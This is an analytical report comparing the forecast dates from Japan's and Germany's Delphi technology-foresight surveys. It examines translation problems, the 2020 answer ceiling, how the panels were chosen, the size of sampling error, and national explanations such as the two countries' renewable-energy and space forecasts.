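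Some topics assumed Japanese institutions or surroundings. One was about replacing Japan's school entrance examinations, and another described weeding robots that move like helmet shrimps or a crossbred duck, which Japanese readers know well but hardly any German could picture moving. The German team kept nearly all such topics, including those on volcanoes and strong earthquakes, because dropping them would have left less to compare. The German answers to these topics are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether experts were judging the technology itself or its use in Germany.

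If German committees had written the list, it might have had more topics on rivers that cross borders and fewer on the sea, and Japanese experts would have been the ones judging unfamiliar concerns. A survey written in one country can show how experts elsewhere see that country's agenda, but it is a poor guide to what those experts would put on their own.

### What the 2020 limit hides

The analysts counted "not by 2020" as 2021–2025 because leaving those answers out would have removed different topics in each country and made the forecasts for particle physics, which has many distant goals, look too early.

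The convention has a side effect that a small example makes clear. Suppose that 60 of 100 experts in each of two panels tick "not by 2020". In one panel these 60 expect the technology in 2030, and in the other they expect it never to arrive. The formula for the realisation year gives the same result for both:

2020 + 5 × (50.5 − 40)/61 = 2020.9.

If all 100 experts tick the last box, the result is 2022.5, the latest date the survey can produce. A date between 2020 and 2022.5 therefore shows how many experts chose that box, but not when they expected the technology.

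The 2020 limit inflates the agreement between countries. When both medians lie beyond 2020, their recorded dates can't be more than two and a half years apart, so the topic counts among the 62 per cent with dates less than three years apart. The limit also shrinks the gap when only one panel's median lies beyond it. Japanese experts expected international systems for transferring water in 2015, and German experts expected them after 2020. The recorded gap cannot exceed seven and a half years, however late the Germans thought the systems would come.

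The effect on the overall averages is probably small, because most of the forecast dates were well before 2020. But it is serious for the technologies forecast furthest into the future, such as fusion power, where the two countries appear to agree most closely. Kuwahara and colleagues warn readers not to take these dates literally.

Publishing the share of experts who expect a technology never to arrive would help show disagreements that forecast dates can conceal. In the Mini-Delphi, both panels gave 2019 for microprocessors made with living cells, but 25 per cent of the Japanese experts and 14 per cent of the Germans thought they would never be built.

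### Which checks catch which errors

The German team relied on back-translation to check that the translation kept the original meaning. Schoua-Glusberg (2013) points out that, in the usual version of this method, checkers compare the original with the back-translation, and nobody assesses the translated text that respondents will read. The German team improved on this by having its scientists read and revise the German text.

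In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr examined records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people compared the same originals with the same back-translations, they did not flag the same errors. Behr then had native speakers check the actual translations, which showed that back-translation had found some problems but missed many others and raised many false alarms.

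Translating a questionnaire back into its original language can fail to reveal a misleading word, because the word may translate back perfectly. The English word "depressed" may mean only sad, while the German *depressiv* suggests an illness, yet *depressiv* translates back as "depressed". Similarly, *total* translates back as the Japanese *totaru*, so the checker sees nothing wrong.

Researchers still disagree about how useful back-translation is. In *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires*, Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017) report a consensus among specialists in medical questionnaires that reviewing back-translations is an important step. This is compatible with Behr's results, since these specialists combine back-translation with several other steps, including pilot tests. Behr and Hanke (2019) likewise consider back-translation a problem mainly when it is the only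 check.

The main alternative is team translation. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) advise survey designers to have at least two translators work independently and then meet to settle the differences between their versions. Two translators of the flying-boats topic might have chosen words for different vehicles, and the team would have seen from the disagreement that the term was unclear.

Other problems require a change to the source questionnaire. Behr (2023) recommends trial translations before that questionnaire is final, so that its designers can delete a question, reword it or add a note for translators. For example, a note can explain that "sense of direction" in life means an idea of how someone would like their future to be. The German team could not change the source questionnaire because the Japanese experts had already answered it.

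*Measurement instruments in international surveys* (Behr, Braun and Dorer, 2016) distinguishes checks before a survey, such as pretests, from checks afterwards, such as data analysis or extra surveys. One useful pretest is the cognitive interview, in which a few people explain what they think a question means. The table shows which checks would probably have caught the Japanese-German problems.

| Wording | Problem | Would back-translation catch it? | Better check |
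|---|---|---|---|
| "Flying boats" | The translation names a particular vehicle | Probably | Asking the authors what they meant |
| "Totally informed society" | The word has different associations | No | Interviews with German experts |
| "Totally loss-free" energy | Experts take a loose phrase literally | No | Interviews, then rewording the original |
| "Shortage of capital" | The option is too narrow | Perhaps | Interviews, then comparing related options in the results |
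| "Environmental standards" | The meaning depends on the country | No | Trial translation before the original is final |

After the survey, the German team relied mainly on respondents' comments and the pattern of their answers to check whether experts had understood the questions. Kuwahara and colleagues argue that the fairly uniform answers show that experts understood the technical terms. This is weak evidence, because a whole panel can misread a term in the same way, and the second round brings answers closer together whether or not the reading is right. Comments are more useful, but experts who misread a question without noticing won't report the problem.

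The most direct test would be to split a panel at random and give each half a different translation. Comparing their answers would show the effect of wording within a single country, but small panels would limit what the test could detect. Germany had 53 experts on transport, or about 26 for each version. With a typical German spread of nine years, chance alone could separate the two halves by four or five years. The test could detect a translation error that shifted forecasts by ten years, the size of the gap over flying boats, but it would miss many smaller errors.

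## Who sits on the panel, and how much is chance

Two panels can read a question the same way and still give different dates because their members are different kinds of people. The dates can also differ by chance, since another 50 experts of the same kind would have produced a slightly different median. Anyone explaining a gap by national industry or culture first has to allow for both.

### How each country found its experts

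Kuwahara and colleagues report that NISTEP started its list of experts with the people who had answered Japan's fourth survey in 1986, and added new names where a field was short of experts or unbalanced. The committees for each field then made the final choice, balancing industry, universities and government. Of the people they chose, 83 per cent answered the first round. Because the list started with earlier respondents, many had filled in a similar questionnaire about five years before, and some may have remembered its results.

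The German team had no list of experts and searched public directories, mainly a guide to universities and research institutes and a handbook of large and medium-sized companies. These showed where people worked but gave only a rough idea of what they knew, so the team sent many of them questionnaires for more than one field. It posted 6,627 questionnaires to 3,534 people, of whom 1,056, or 30 per cent, replied.

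Kuwahara and colleagues consider a 30 per cent response rate good for a country's first survey of this kind. They attribute the refusals partly to uncertainty about people's fields and partly to distrust of government planning in science. One German respondent hoped that the survey would have no effect on policy, because nobody can predict science. If many people who shared this view did not reply, the German panels contained too few sceptics. This problem could have affected the Japanese panels less, because only one person in six did not reply.

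On paper, the respondents in the two countries were much alike.

| Share of respondents | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Work in companies | 38% | 41% |
| Work in universities | 37% | 38% |
| Work in public research institutes | 15% | 15% |
| Do research and development | 79% | 81% |
| Under 40 | 5% | 22% |
| Women | 1% | 4% |

Even the difference in age may be smaller than it looks. Heads of department often passed the questionnaire to a younger colleague, who tended to enter their own name in Germany and the boss's name in Japan.

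These are national totals, but each topic went to a much smaller panel in one field. The two countries also divide the sciences differently. The German life-science panel consisted mostly of biologists, who could not answer questions about electrical circuits that imitate living things, because in Germany that work belongs to electronics and materials science. The German team found no real expert for some topics on minerals, including the recovery of helium from air.

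Respondents' ratings of their own knowledge show that few were specialists on a typical topic. Kuwahara and colleagues turned these ratings into an index as they did the ratings of importance, counting "none" as zero. The average was about 25 out of 100, which is what a panel would score if everybody ticked "low". It was slightly higher in Japan than in Germany.

### Small panels of real specialists

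Space and particle physics were the exceptions. NISTEP covered both fields in one questionnaire, which 248 people completed. The German team thought it made more sense to survey the two communities separately. It found 63 space experts in its directories and another 77 in handbooks on space, and 29 of these 140 people completed both rounds. In particle physics it approached 128 people, and 22 completed both rounds. Most people with lesser reputations did not reply, so the remaining German respondents were highly expert.

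They rated their own knowledge much higher than the Japanese respondents did. Part of this difference comes from the Japanese questionnaire, in which particle physicists also had to go through the topics on rockets and satellites. Each time one of them ticked "none" for their knowledge of a topic, the Japanese average fell.

The German space panel's dates were almost three years earlier than the Japanese panel's, the largest difference in any field. But the German particle physicists, who were just as select, gave nearly the same average date as the Japanese. If expertise alone had made the German space panel optimistic, the German particle physicists should have been optimistic too. Kuwahara and colleagues also point to differences in how the two countries organise space research.

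In particle physics the effect was clearer in the spread of forecast dates, which was seven years in Germany and eight in Japan, although German spreads were wider in most fields. Kuwahara and colleagues think that members of such a closed community judge from the same background. They agreed closely on dates even though particle physicists in both countries were less sure of their forecasts than experts in any other field. A narrow spread can therefore mean that panel members know one another's work, and it is poor evidence that they are right.

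### One topic, two fields

Two topics appeared in the questionnaires of two different fields. They make it possible to compare different kinds of expert within the same country.

| Topic | Panel | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective means of preventing the spread of cancer | Life sciences | 2007 | 2010 |
| | Medicine | 2011 | Within a year of 2010 |
| Manned laboratory on Mars | Space | After 2020 | After 2020 |
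| | Construction | After 2020 | 2016 |

The two Japanese panels' cancer forecasts were four years apart, a wider gap than between Japanese and German life scientists (three years) or between the two countries' medical panels (at most about two). Kuwahara and colleagues suggest that doctors who have tried to prevent cancer from spreading in real patients are more disillusioned than laboratory researchers. That sounds plausible, but it should apply to German doctors too, and the two German panels differed by only one year.

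If Japan had asked only its life scientists about cancer and Germany only its doctors, the Japanese would have looked more optimistic than the Germans. If Japan had asked only its doctors and Germany only its life scientists, the Germans would have forecast about the same date as the Japanese or an earlier one.

The space and construction panels' forecasts for a laboratory on Mars differed in Germany but not in Japan. Only a few of the architects on the German construction panel answered this topic, and most of those said they knew little about it. They were very unsure of the date but agreed closely with one another. Kuwahara and colleagues attribute the architects' early forecast to their lack of knowledge. The gap between the German panels is at least four years and may be much larger, because the space experts' date lies beyond the questionnaire's 2020 limit.

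The same construction panels also forecast when ordinary citizens would be able to stay in space for long periods. The German forecast was at least 16 years earlier than the Japanese one, the widest gap in the comparison. The few Germans who answered rated their knowledge very low and foresaw hardly any technical obstacles. The Japanese respondents, who were more numerous and knew more, expected technical problems and a lack of funding. The gap probably reflects the guesses of a few architects rather than German enthusiasm for space travel.

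On both topics, changing the field within one country moved the forecast date by four years or more, while the typical gap between Japan and Germany was a little over two years. Two topics are too few to show how much the choice of field usually matters.

### Are specialists too optimistic about their own field?

Kuwahara and colleagues concluded from their literature review that surveys should include well-informed people who do not work on the subject, as well as leading specialists. Scientists choose subjects that promise good results or help their careers, and they need to win money and support to continue, so they tend to think better of their own subject than of others. Shrum interviewed more than 100 experts for a 1985 study and found that this bias was stronger in less innovative areas. In an experiment that Rowe and others described in 1991, adding one particularly knowledgeable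 expert to a group made the group's estimates less valid.

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, tested this idea on two surveys, an Austrian one from 1998 and the German one that Kuwahara and colleagues compared with Japan's. The more highly respondents rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Top-rated experts in companies were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, especially about whether a technology would be realised, how innovative it was and whether their country could lead in exploiting it. The effect was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, which fits Shrum's interviews. Tichy attributes the effect to specialists' personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put a technology into use and spread it.

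The specialists may have been more optimistic because they knew of progress that others had missed. Only a comparison with later events could show whether they were right. However, knowledge alone does not easily explain why experts in companies were more optimistic than equally confident experts elsewhere.

The bias hardly matters for the Japanese-German averages. If company experts gave dates two years earlier than everyone else, the German panels' share of them, which was three percentage points higher, would move the German average by 0.06 years, or about three weeks. A single panel could be affected far more, because its mix of members may differ from the national one.

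The way the German team recruited its energy panel may have widened the gap in energy forecasts, but it cannot have created the whole pattern. The team wanted as many energy respondents as Japan had, so it also wrote to members of an engineering society's energy section and of the Forum for Future Energy. These people may well be hopeful about new sources of energy, which might explain why the German dates were earlier in the cluster of 13 topics on renewable energy and energy saving. But five of those topics went to the construction, materials and life-science panels, which the team had recruited in the usual way, and the German dates for those were also earlier, by one to four years.

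Kuwahara and colleagues compared whole fields and found no significant link between experts' knowledge and the dates they forecast. This is compatible with Tichy's result, because opposite preferences can cancel out within a field. A specialist in solar cells may give early dates for solar power and dismiss nuclear fusion, while a nuclear physicist does the reverse. Across single topics, Kuwahara and colleagues found that experts in both countries rated the technologies they knew better as more important. A panel's importance scores therefore depend partly on which specialists happen to sit on it.

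Tichy recommends panels that mix experts with different degrees of knowledge and different employers, and considers self-rating a suitable way to select them. Such a mix guards against the optimism of insiders, but the answers about Mars and space travel show that people with almost no knowledge can be optimistic too. No simple correction, such as adding two years to every specialist's date, would remove both errors.

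A more direct check would compare only the Japanese and German respondents who rated their knowledge of a topic as high. Both countries published their answers separately, but the joint report compared the answers of everyone with at least some knowledge. With German panels of about 50 people, many topics would have very few highly knowledgeable respondents, and their median would depend heavily on chance.

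### How large is the effect of chance?

Kuwahara and colleagues suspect that some of the widest gaps arose by chance because the panels were small. The following estimate of chance's overall contribution is this report's own calculation from their published figures.

A bell curve of the gaps between dates, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3.4 years, closely matches the shares of topics on which the dates were less than one, two and three years apart. On this curve, about two thirds of the gaps are smaller than 3.4 years.

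The second step is to ask how far a panel's median would typically lie from the median of all comparable experts. This distance is the standard error. If the answers follow a bell curve, then

standard error of the median ≈ 1.25 × σ/√n,

where n is the number of respondents and σ the standard deviation of their answers. Since the middle half of a bell curve is 1.35 standard deviations wide,

σ ≈ spread/1.35.

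The average spreads of nine years in Germany and eight in Japan give σ ≈ 6.7 and σ ≈ 5.9. An average panel had about 50 people in Germany and 150 in Japan. The standard errors are therefore

Germany: 1.25 × 6.7/√50 ≈ 1.18 years

Japan: 1.25 × 5.9/√150 ≈ 0.60 years.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the typical gap due to chance is

√(1.18² + 0.60²) ≈ 1.3 years.

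Chance accounts for about 15 per cent of the total variance (1.32²/3.4², the ratio of the squared standard deviations).

This estimate is probably too low for many topics, because respondents who ticked "none" for their knowledge of one did not count. With 30 German and 70 Japanese respondents, the standard errors rise to 1.52 and 0.89 years. Chance then produces a typical gap of about 1.8 years and accounts for 27 per cent of the variance.

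The next table shows what would have happened if experts in the two countries had held the same views and their medians had differed only by chance.

| Gap between the dates | Observed | Chance alone, 50 and 150 people | Chance alone, 30 and 70 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 24% | 55% | 43% |
| Under 2 years | 44% | 87% | 74% |
| Under 3 years | 62% | 98% | 91% |

The actual gaps were clearly larger than chance would produce. But a two-year gap on a single topic is weak evidence that Japanese and German experts disagreed.

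Among other assumptions, the calculation treats respondents as a random draw from all suitable experts, but they were the ones who chose to reply. The resulting bias does not shrink as a panel grows. The estimate leaves out this bias, which may cause some of the other 73 to 85 per cent of the variance.

The calculation also treats the answers as independent, although the second round had already drawn them together. This narrowed the spread without removing the chance error in the first-round median. If the spreads would have been a quarter wider without it, chance would account for 24 per cent of the variance with the larger panels and 42 per cent with the smaller ones.

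Two other simplifications make chance look too important. The questionnaire's 2020 limit shrank some gaps, and the bell curve predicts that none of the 1,146 topics would have a gap of 13 years or more, when at least ten did. These extreme gaps need their own explanations, such as a misread question or a need that only one country had.

Forecasts may also differ by chance when a panel is very small. Only five Germans answered a second-round question about surveying with gyroscopes and motion sensors, compared with 65 Japanese. The Germans forecast 1995, six years earlier than the Japanese. If the answers were spread about as widely as average, chance would typically produce a gap of 3.8 years between panels of these sizes, and a gap of six years or more about one time in eight.

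The same method can test the forecasts about the spread of cancer. The Japanese life-science and medical panels had 181 and 139 members, so chance would typically separate their forecasts by one year, or by 1.4 years if only half the members judged this topic. Their forecasts were four years apart, which is unlikely to be chance. The two German panels had 66 and 38 members, so chance would typically separate their forecasts by at least 1.9 years. Their one-year difference could be chance, but the panels were too small to rule out a real difference of two or three years between doctors and life scientists.

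## National industry and research strength

Chance explains only part of the gap between Japanese and German dates, and differences in industrial strength may explain some of the rest. Around 1990 Japan was among the world leaders in electronics, and chemicals were one of Germany's strongest industries. If experts expect early success in whatever their own country does well, Japanese experts should give earlier dates than German experts for electronics, and later dates for chemicals.

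Experts in the country that leads in a technology can reasonably be expected to forecast an earlier date for it than experts elsewhere, and the gap should grow with the lead. A good forecast depends on facts that outsiders learn late or never, such as how well the prototype works, whether a company has decided to build the factory, and how much money a ministry has promised. Experts in the leading country know these facts, and some of them make the decisions. They also gain if other people believe in the technology.

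This bundles together three routes from a national lead to an early date, and they don't predict the same things.

People close to the work see progress before anyone publishes it, and they also see what fails. This makes the leading country's forecasts better informed but not always earlier. Satoh and colleagues linked Japan's late dates for picture recognition to this kind of experience. If better information explains why panels differ, the leading country's panel should be more confident in its dates, and those dates should be more accurate.

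Experts whose companies or ministries plan to introduce a technology are partly forecasting their own actions. They should therefore give early dates for its practical and widespread use at home, but their plans should hardly affect the dates they give for scientific explanations, since nobody can schedule a discovery. A country with weak research can still have firm plans to buy and install a technology.

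Researchers and companies benefit when their technology seems close to arriving. If this interest shapes their forecasts, they should give dates that turn out to be too early, rate the technology as highly important and report few obstacles. The effect should be strongest among people who work on the technology, like the optimistic company specialists in Tichy's study. It can occur wherever an industry has something to sell, even if that industry does not lead the world.

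### Electronics and chemicals

The averages for whole fields seem to support the argument. Japanese experts gave the earlier average date for information and electronics, and German experts did so for materials. Kuwahara and colleagues think this reflects the two countries' industrial specialisation, since much of the work on new materials belongs to the chemical industry. Each panel also gave a relatively high importance rating to the field that matched its country's industry, as expected under the interest route.

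But electronics and chemicals are only two of the 16 fields, and the dates differed most in others. Kuwahara and colleagues report considerable gaps in space, communications, transport, and culture and lifestyles.

Another weakness of the materials result is that German experts thought the United States was far ahead in materials research, and they rated Japan quite highly too. If a national lead made them optimistic, it was in making and selling chemicals rather than in research. Their optimism also didn't cover the whole field. On 11 materials topics about structures a few nanometres across, the German dates were often a year or two later than the Japanese ones. One of these topics was polymer processing, which is closely tied to the chemical industry. The widest gap was over mass-producing new materials with ion and particle beams, which Japanese experts expected in 2006 and German experts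 in 2010.

### Research level and early dates

In the second round, both surveys asked which countries were ahead in research on each topic. Japanese respondents said whether Japan was ahead of other countries, level with them or behind. German respondents chose one or more leaders from a list of the United States, Japan, Germany and "other countries". The two scales can't be compared directly, but each shows where a panel thought its own country was strong.

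The Japanese and German panels both rated their own country's research higher on topics they expected to be realized soon. Japanese experts rated Japan's research very low on topics they expected only in the distant future. On topics led by the United States, German experts expected some results early and others late.

This pattern is weaker support for the argument than it appears, because the stage of the technology could also produce it. Japanese experts thought Japan was level with or ahead of other countries on 71 per cent of topics about widespread use, but on only 12 per cent of topics about explaining a phenomenon. Both panels dated widespread use earliest and explanations latest, so a Japanese expert who ignored national strength would still have given early dates where Japan was strong.

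Comparing the two countries' forecast dates for the same field is a fairer test. The table covers six fields in which both panels' views of their own research are clear.

| Field | Japanese view of Japan's research | German view of Germany's research | Who should give earlier dates | Who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and electronics | Level with other countries | Weakest of all fields | Japan | Japan |
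| Communications | Ahead | Weak | Japan | Germany |
| Environment | Behind | First in the world | Germany | About the same |
| Transport | Ahead | First in the world | Unclear | Japan |
| Space | Far behind | Weak | Unclear | Germany |
| Life sciences | Far behind | Weak | Unclear | About the same |

A clear prediction is possible in only three of the fields, and it is correct in one. German experts ranked their country first in the world in five fields: environment, transport, energy, construction, and mineral and water resources. In none of the five was their average forecast date clearly earlier than the Japanese one.

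These are averages over dozens of topics, so they could hide an effect on particular technologies. They are also opinions about research, and a country can be strong in research without having much industry. Still, if a research lead regularly made forecast dates several years earlier, the averages should show some trace of it.

#### Communications, space and transport

Communications is the clearest counter-example. German experts' forecasts were on average 1.8 years earlier than Japanese experts' forecasts, although the Germans rated their own research low and Japan's quite high. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest that geography played a part, because it is harder to extend a network to remote parts of Japan than across central Europe. Japanese experts also named cost as an obstacle much more often than German experts did.

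On individual topics, plans seem to have mattered more than research. German experts expected mobile phones that could reach anyone in the world to arrive in 2002, while Japanese experts expected them in 2007. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that Germany already had some mobile networks and was preparing more. The panels disagreed about this service, which somebody had to build, but they gave the same dates for small telephones and a radio technique for consumer networks, which are closer to the equipment itself. Plans don't explain every difference, though. German experts also gave the earlier date, 2001 against 2004, for a digital telephone network covering virtually all countries, which no single country could bring about.

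The German panel forecast earlier dates for space technologies than the Japanese panel did, even though both thought their own country's research was weak. Funding probably explains some of the difference, along with the selective membership of the German panel. Germany shared the cost of its projects through the European Space Agency, while Japan ran most of its programme alone. On a typical space topic, 70 per cent of Japanese experts named lack of funding as an obstacle.

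German experts gave later dates for transport than Japanese experts did, although they thought Germany led the world in it. This is only weak evidence against a link between national strength and earlier forecasts, because Japanese experts thought Japan was ahead too, and the two panels could not both give earlier dates. National strength still does not easily explain some topics. German experts expected winter tyres that grip like studded ones without damaging the road in 2004, five years after the Japanese date, even though Germany had a large car industry. They also expected trains that brake automatically for obstacles on the track five years later than Japanese experts did, and named high cost as a reason.

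#### Cancer: a lead that changed sides

Japanese experts rated their country's research in medicine and the life sciences far behind that of other countries. They nevertheless forecast earlier dates than German experts did for several topics on cancer. For example, they expected a simple blood test for early diagnosis in 2001, while German experts expected it in 2004.

Japanese life scientists had previously given the earlier dates, but in the Mini-Delphi a few years later, the German experts expected new treatments sooner, including ways to prevent cancer from spreading. A country's research strength rarely changes that fast. The Mini-Delphi used different panels and slightly different wording, and either could more easily have caused the reversal.

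### Renewable energy

The 13 topics on renewable energy and energy saving are the best evidence for national strength as an explanation, because the German date was earlier on every one. The table gives the dates for 12 of them.

| Topic | Japan | Germany | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling with solar heat and heat pumps | 2002 | 1998 | 4 |
| Megawatt-scale wind power | 2004 | 1999 | 5 |
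| Feed or fuel from livestock waste | 2005 | 2002 | 3 |
| Fuel cells that give houses heat and power | 2005 | 2003 | 2 |
| Houses designed to use the sun's heat directly | 2006 | 2001 | 5 |
| Solar cells for household electricity | 2007 | 2006 | 1 |
| Cheap energy from waste by biotechnology | 2007 | 2004 | 3 |
| Buildings that supply their own energy | 2008 | 2007 | 1 |
| Solar energy stored in biochemical form | 2009 | 2006 | 3 |
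| Worldwide energy production from biomass | 2009 | 2002 | 7 |
| Solar cells with an efficiency above 50 per cent | 2010 | 2007 | 3 |
| Clean energy turned into hydrogen for transport | 2013 | 2010 | 3 |

The average gap is 3.3 years. Chance is an unlikely explanation, at least for the topics that went to the energy panels. Each country's energy panel had about 145 members, so with a typical spread of answers, chance would separate the panels' dates by only about one year, or a little more if many members skipped a topic. Seven of the topics in the table come from the energy questionnaire, and together they would move the average of its 51 topics by only about half a year.

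Kuwahara and colleagues attribute the five-year gap on wind power to Germany's very advanced research, which they attribute in turn to the environmental movement. For the other topics, they suggest that the movement had changed how Germans thought about saving energy. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey can't separate them, because the movement could have affected the forecast dates through research or through attitudes.

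Public concerns affect forecasts partly through research funding and industry. Between 1982 and 1993, the share of the German research ministry's budget spent on preventive research, which includes ecology, climate and health, rose from 9.1 to 18.1 per cent. When voters worry about the environment, ministries fund wind turbines, and the engineers who build the turbines expect the technology soon. Their early forecasts then reflect a real national lead that politics helped create.

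The other possible explanation is that experts who want a clean energy supply expect it sooner than the state of the technology justifies. German experts also rated the 13 topics as more important than Japanese experts did, which fits this explanation. But the higher ratings fit the first explanation equally well, since countries tend to fund what they consider important.

Two findings suggest that experts' hopes do not fully explain the differences in their forecasts. German experts rated buildings that supply their own energy far more important than Japanese experts did, yet the two groups' forecast dates were only one year apart. German and Japanese dates were also about the same in the environment field overall, although the German dates should have been earlier if concern about the environment generally brought dates forward. The dates were similar even though the 20 topics on which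 German experts saw their largest research lead over Japan all concerned the environment, from recycling clothes to measuring the effects of acid rain on water.

That second result also counts against a simple research lead as the explanation. Unlike much of the environment field, the renewable-energy topics involve technology that somebody can decide to install. Nearly all 13 are about practical or widespread use, whereas about a third of the environment topics are about explaining something scientifically. The pattern best fits an explanation based on intention, in which German experts expected wind turbines and solar houses early because people around them were planning to build them.

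The German lead may have shrunk where Japan was also investing. The gap for household solar cells was only one year, and Japan had a serious solar programme. In the Mini-Delphi, Japanese experts rated funding and equipment for large thin-film solar cells at 65 out of 100, the highest score they gave any topic. But the gap for very efficient solar cells was three years, so the evidence comes from little more than one topic.

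### Countries that are catching up

Most countries lead in only a few technologies, so their experts are mainly forecasting when their country will follow the leaders. Korea has asked its experts about this directly.

An early comparison by 홍 and 오 (1997), *정보통신분야의 델파이 기술예측 국제비교분석*, found no simple national pattern in the dates that Korean, Japanese, French and German panels forecast for information and communication technologies. The four panels nearly agreed on some technologies and differed widely on others, whereas the strength of a single industry should have shifted a country's dates in one direction.

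Korea's fourth national survey, carried out in 2010 and 2011, covered 652 technologies expected by 2035. For each one, experts forecast separate dates for Korea and for the most advanced countries, and rated Korea's level as a percentage of the leader's. Korea's average level was 63.4 per cent, according to Choi and Choi in *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* (2015). The experts ranked the United States first in 495 technologies, Japan in 141 and the European Union in 32.

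Korea scored above 80 per cent on only 18 of the 652 technologies. Nine of these were in information, electronics and communication, a field with just 55 technologies. The experts also expected technologies in this field to arrive first, in 2019 on average, compared with 2021 for all fields and 2022 for life sciences and healthcare. This fits the industrial explanation. However, Japanese and German experts had also put communications among their earliest fields 20 years before, even though the German experts thought their own country's research in it was weak, so electronics may simply advance quickly everywhere.

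Korean experts also had a reason to make a technology look close. The government uses the survey to choose the strategic technologies in its five-year science plan, and the largest group of respondents, 31.6 per cent, chose more research funding as the top policy priority. An expert who wants a field in the plan might give it an early date or stress how far behind Korea is, so self-interest can bias the answers in either direction.

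Asking one panel when a technology will arrive at home and abroad measures the domestic delay its experts expect. Korea Biomedical Review's *Experts predict gap of 3-5 years with US, Europe and Japan* describes another Delphi survey by the same Korean institute. Its experts thought Korea would probably reach widespread use of stem cell technology before Japan but would lag behind it on gene therapy, so the gap they expected varied by technology. A Japanese panel might have ranked the two countries differently, but showing that would take a second panel.

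Past results give little sign that leading countries forecast better. Choi and Choi report that, of 1,109 technologies Korea's first survey, in 1994, had expected by 2010, 470 had fully come true and 331 partly, or 72 per cent in total. Reviewers of Japan's first five surveys found around 70 per cent on a similarly generous count. The lists were different and "partly" is loosely defined, so the two figures can't be used to rank the countries. But if being closer to the research made forecasts much more accurate, Japan, which led in far more technologies, should have had a clear advantage.

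## How to tell the explanations apart

The five-year gap between the German and Japanese dates for wind power could come from strong German research, firm plans to build turbines, a panel full of clean-energy supporters, or a public that wanted wind power. Researchers can rarely tell from a single gap which explanation is right, but they can check the different results each one implies for other topics and groups of experts.

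### Four comparisons

The table shows what should happen if one explanation alone caused the gaps between two countries' forecast dates. "Culture" here means a habit that people carry from question to question, such as general optimism or a *response style*, a consistent way of using an answer scale.

| Explanation | Different fields | Early and late stages of a technology | Experts who moved abroad | Topics written jointly |
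|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Gaps on scattered topics | No steady pattern | Answer like others who got the same version | Gaps shrink |
| Choice of experts | Gaps follow the make-up of each panel | No steady pattern | Answer like experts of the same type | Gaps stay |
| National industry | Earlier dates where the country is strong | Widest gaps for practical use | Answer like their new colleagues | Gaps stay |
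| Institutions and needs | Earlier dates where need is greater or rules are looser | Widest gaps for widespread use | Depends on which country they have in mind | Gaps shrink a little |
| Culture | Gaps in the same direction everywhere | Similar gaps at every stage | Answer like those who stayed at home | Gaps stay |

German experts gave earlier dates than Japanese experts on average in space and communications but later ones in transport, which counts against general optimism as the main cause of the gaps between the two countries. However, the German experts were generally a few years more optimistic in the first round, so the second-round feedback may have hidden a national habit. Culture can also affect forecasts for a single technology, as with the German dislike of nursing robots, and comparing fields can't separate that effect from a difference in needs.

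The stage of a technology matters because national needs should strongly affect when people start using a product but hardly affect when a scientific explanation is found, since an explanation, once found, is available everywhere. The Japanese-German survey has enough topics at both stages that chance would change the average size of the gap between the two countries' forecasts by only a fraction of a year.

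Experts who moved abroad offer the best chance of separating the effects of culture from those of surroundings. A Japanese engineer in Munich knows German laboratories and their plans, but she grew up in Japan. If she forecasts the same dates as her Munich colleagues, her surroundings probably matter more than her upbringing. But people who emigrate may be unusual to begin with, so researchers should compare them with people of similar age, field and employer. Surveys of AI researchers suit this comparison because many of these researchers work far from where they studied.

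The Mini-Delphi tested jointly written topics, but it changed too many other things to isolate their effect. A better test would give the same two panels a single list, with half the topics written in each country.

### The ten largest gaps

The table sorts the ten widest gaps in dates by cause, mostly based on Kuwahara and colleagues' comments on each gap. They do not sort the gaps by cause themselves.

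| Topic | Earlier panel | Gap in years | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stays in space for ordinary citizens | Germany | At least 16 | Few German respondents, who knew little |
| Seaweed "pastures" | Japan | 16 | No need in Germany; few German respondents |
| Scientific explanation of sensations | Japan | 16 | Unknown |
| Managing migratory marine life | Germany | 16 | Translation; few German respondents |
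| Advances in research on image communication | Germany | 15 | Vague wording; the Japanese script |
| Breaking odours down into their constituents | Japan | 15 | Little knowledge or little interest in Germany |
| Networks of commuter and business ferries | Japan | 14 | Geography |
| Using deep water for new fishing grounds | Germany | 13–14 | Few German respondents |
| Protecting information from disasters and deliberate damage | Japan | 13–14 | Attitudes to data security; different readings |
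| Plants that store carbohydrates for fuel | Germany | 13 | Unknown |

Three of the ten gaps have one likely cause, five have two, and two have no clear cause. The two unexplained gaps could have any of the causes, so seven of the ten have more than one possible explanation.

Causes can overlap, as in the topic on image communication. Panelists had to say when research would "advance", with no starting point given, so the two panels may have dated different amounts of progress. Japanese experts also named culture as an obstacle, because their script needs much more image processing than an alphabet does. That real difference between the countries would also have made the Japanese date later.

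Kuwahara and colleagues suggest that Germans saw protecting information as a complex problem, often discussed in connection with hacking, while the Japanese were more optimistic about data security. This could reflect a difference in attitude or in how they read the topic, which covered both natural disasters and deliberate damage. If the Germans thought mainly of hackers and the Japanese mainly of earthquakes, they would have been forecasting dates for different achievements.

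Two gaps remain unexplained. German experts expected a scientific explanation of sensations 16 years later than the Japanese did, even though they saw fewer obstacles to it. The other gap is on fuel plants, where the panels were about equally knowledgeable and certain. Kuwahara and colleagues think explaining this gap would require a study of the research itself, so national research strength remains a possible cause. The German date for fuel plants also fits the pattern of early German dates for renewable energy.

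National industry does not obviously explain any of the ten gaps, and the fishing topic is evidence against this explanation. Japan had the most fishing boats and the most experience of deep-water fishing, but the German panel forecast the earliest date for the new fishing grounds.

However, the list doesn't reliably show what causes ordinary gaps, because ranking topics by the size of the gap picks out those with very few respondents, whose medians are the least stable. On five of the ten listed topics, the German respondents were few or knew little about the subject.

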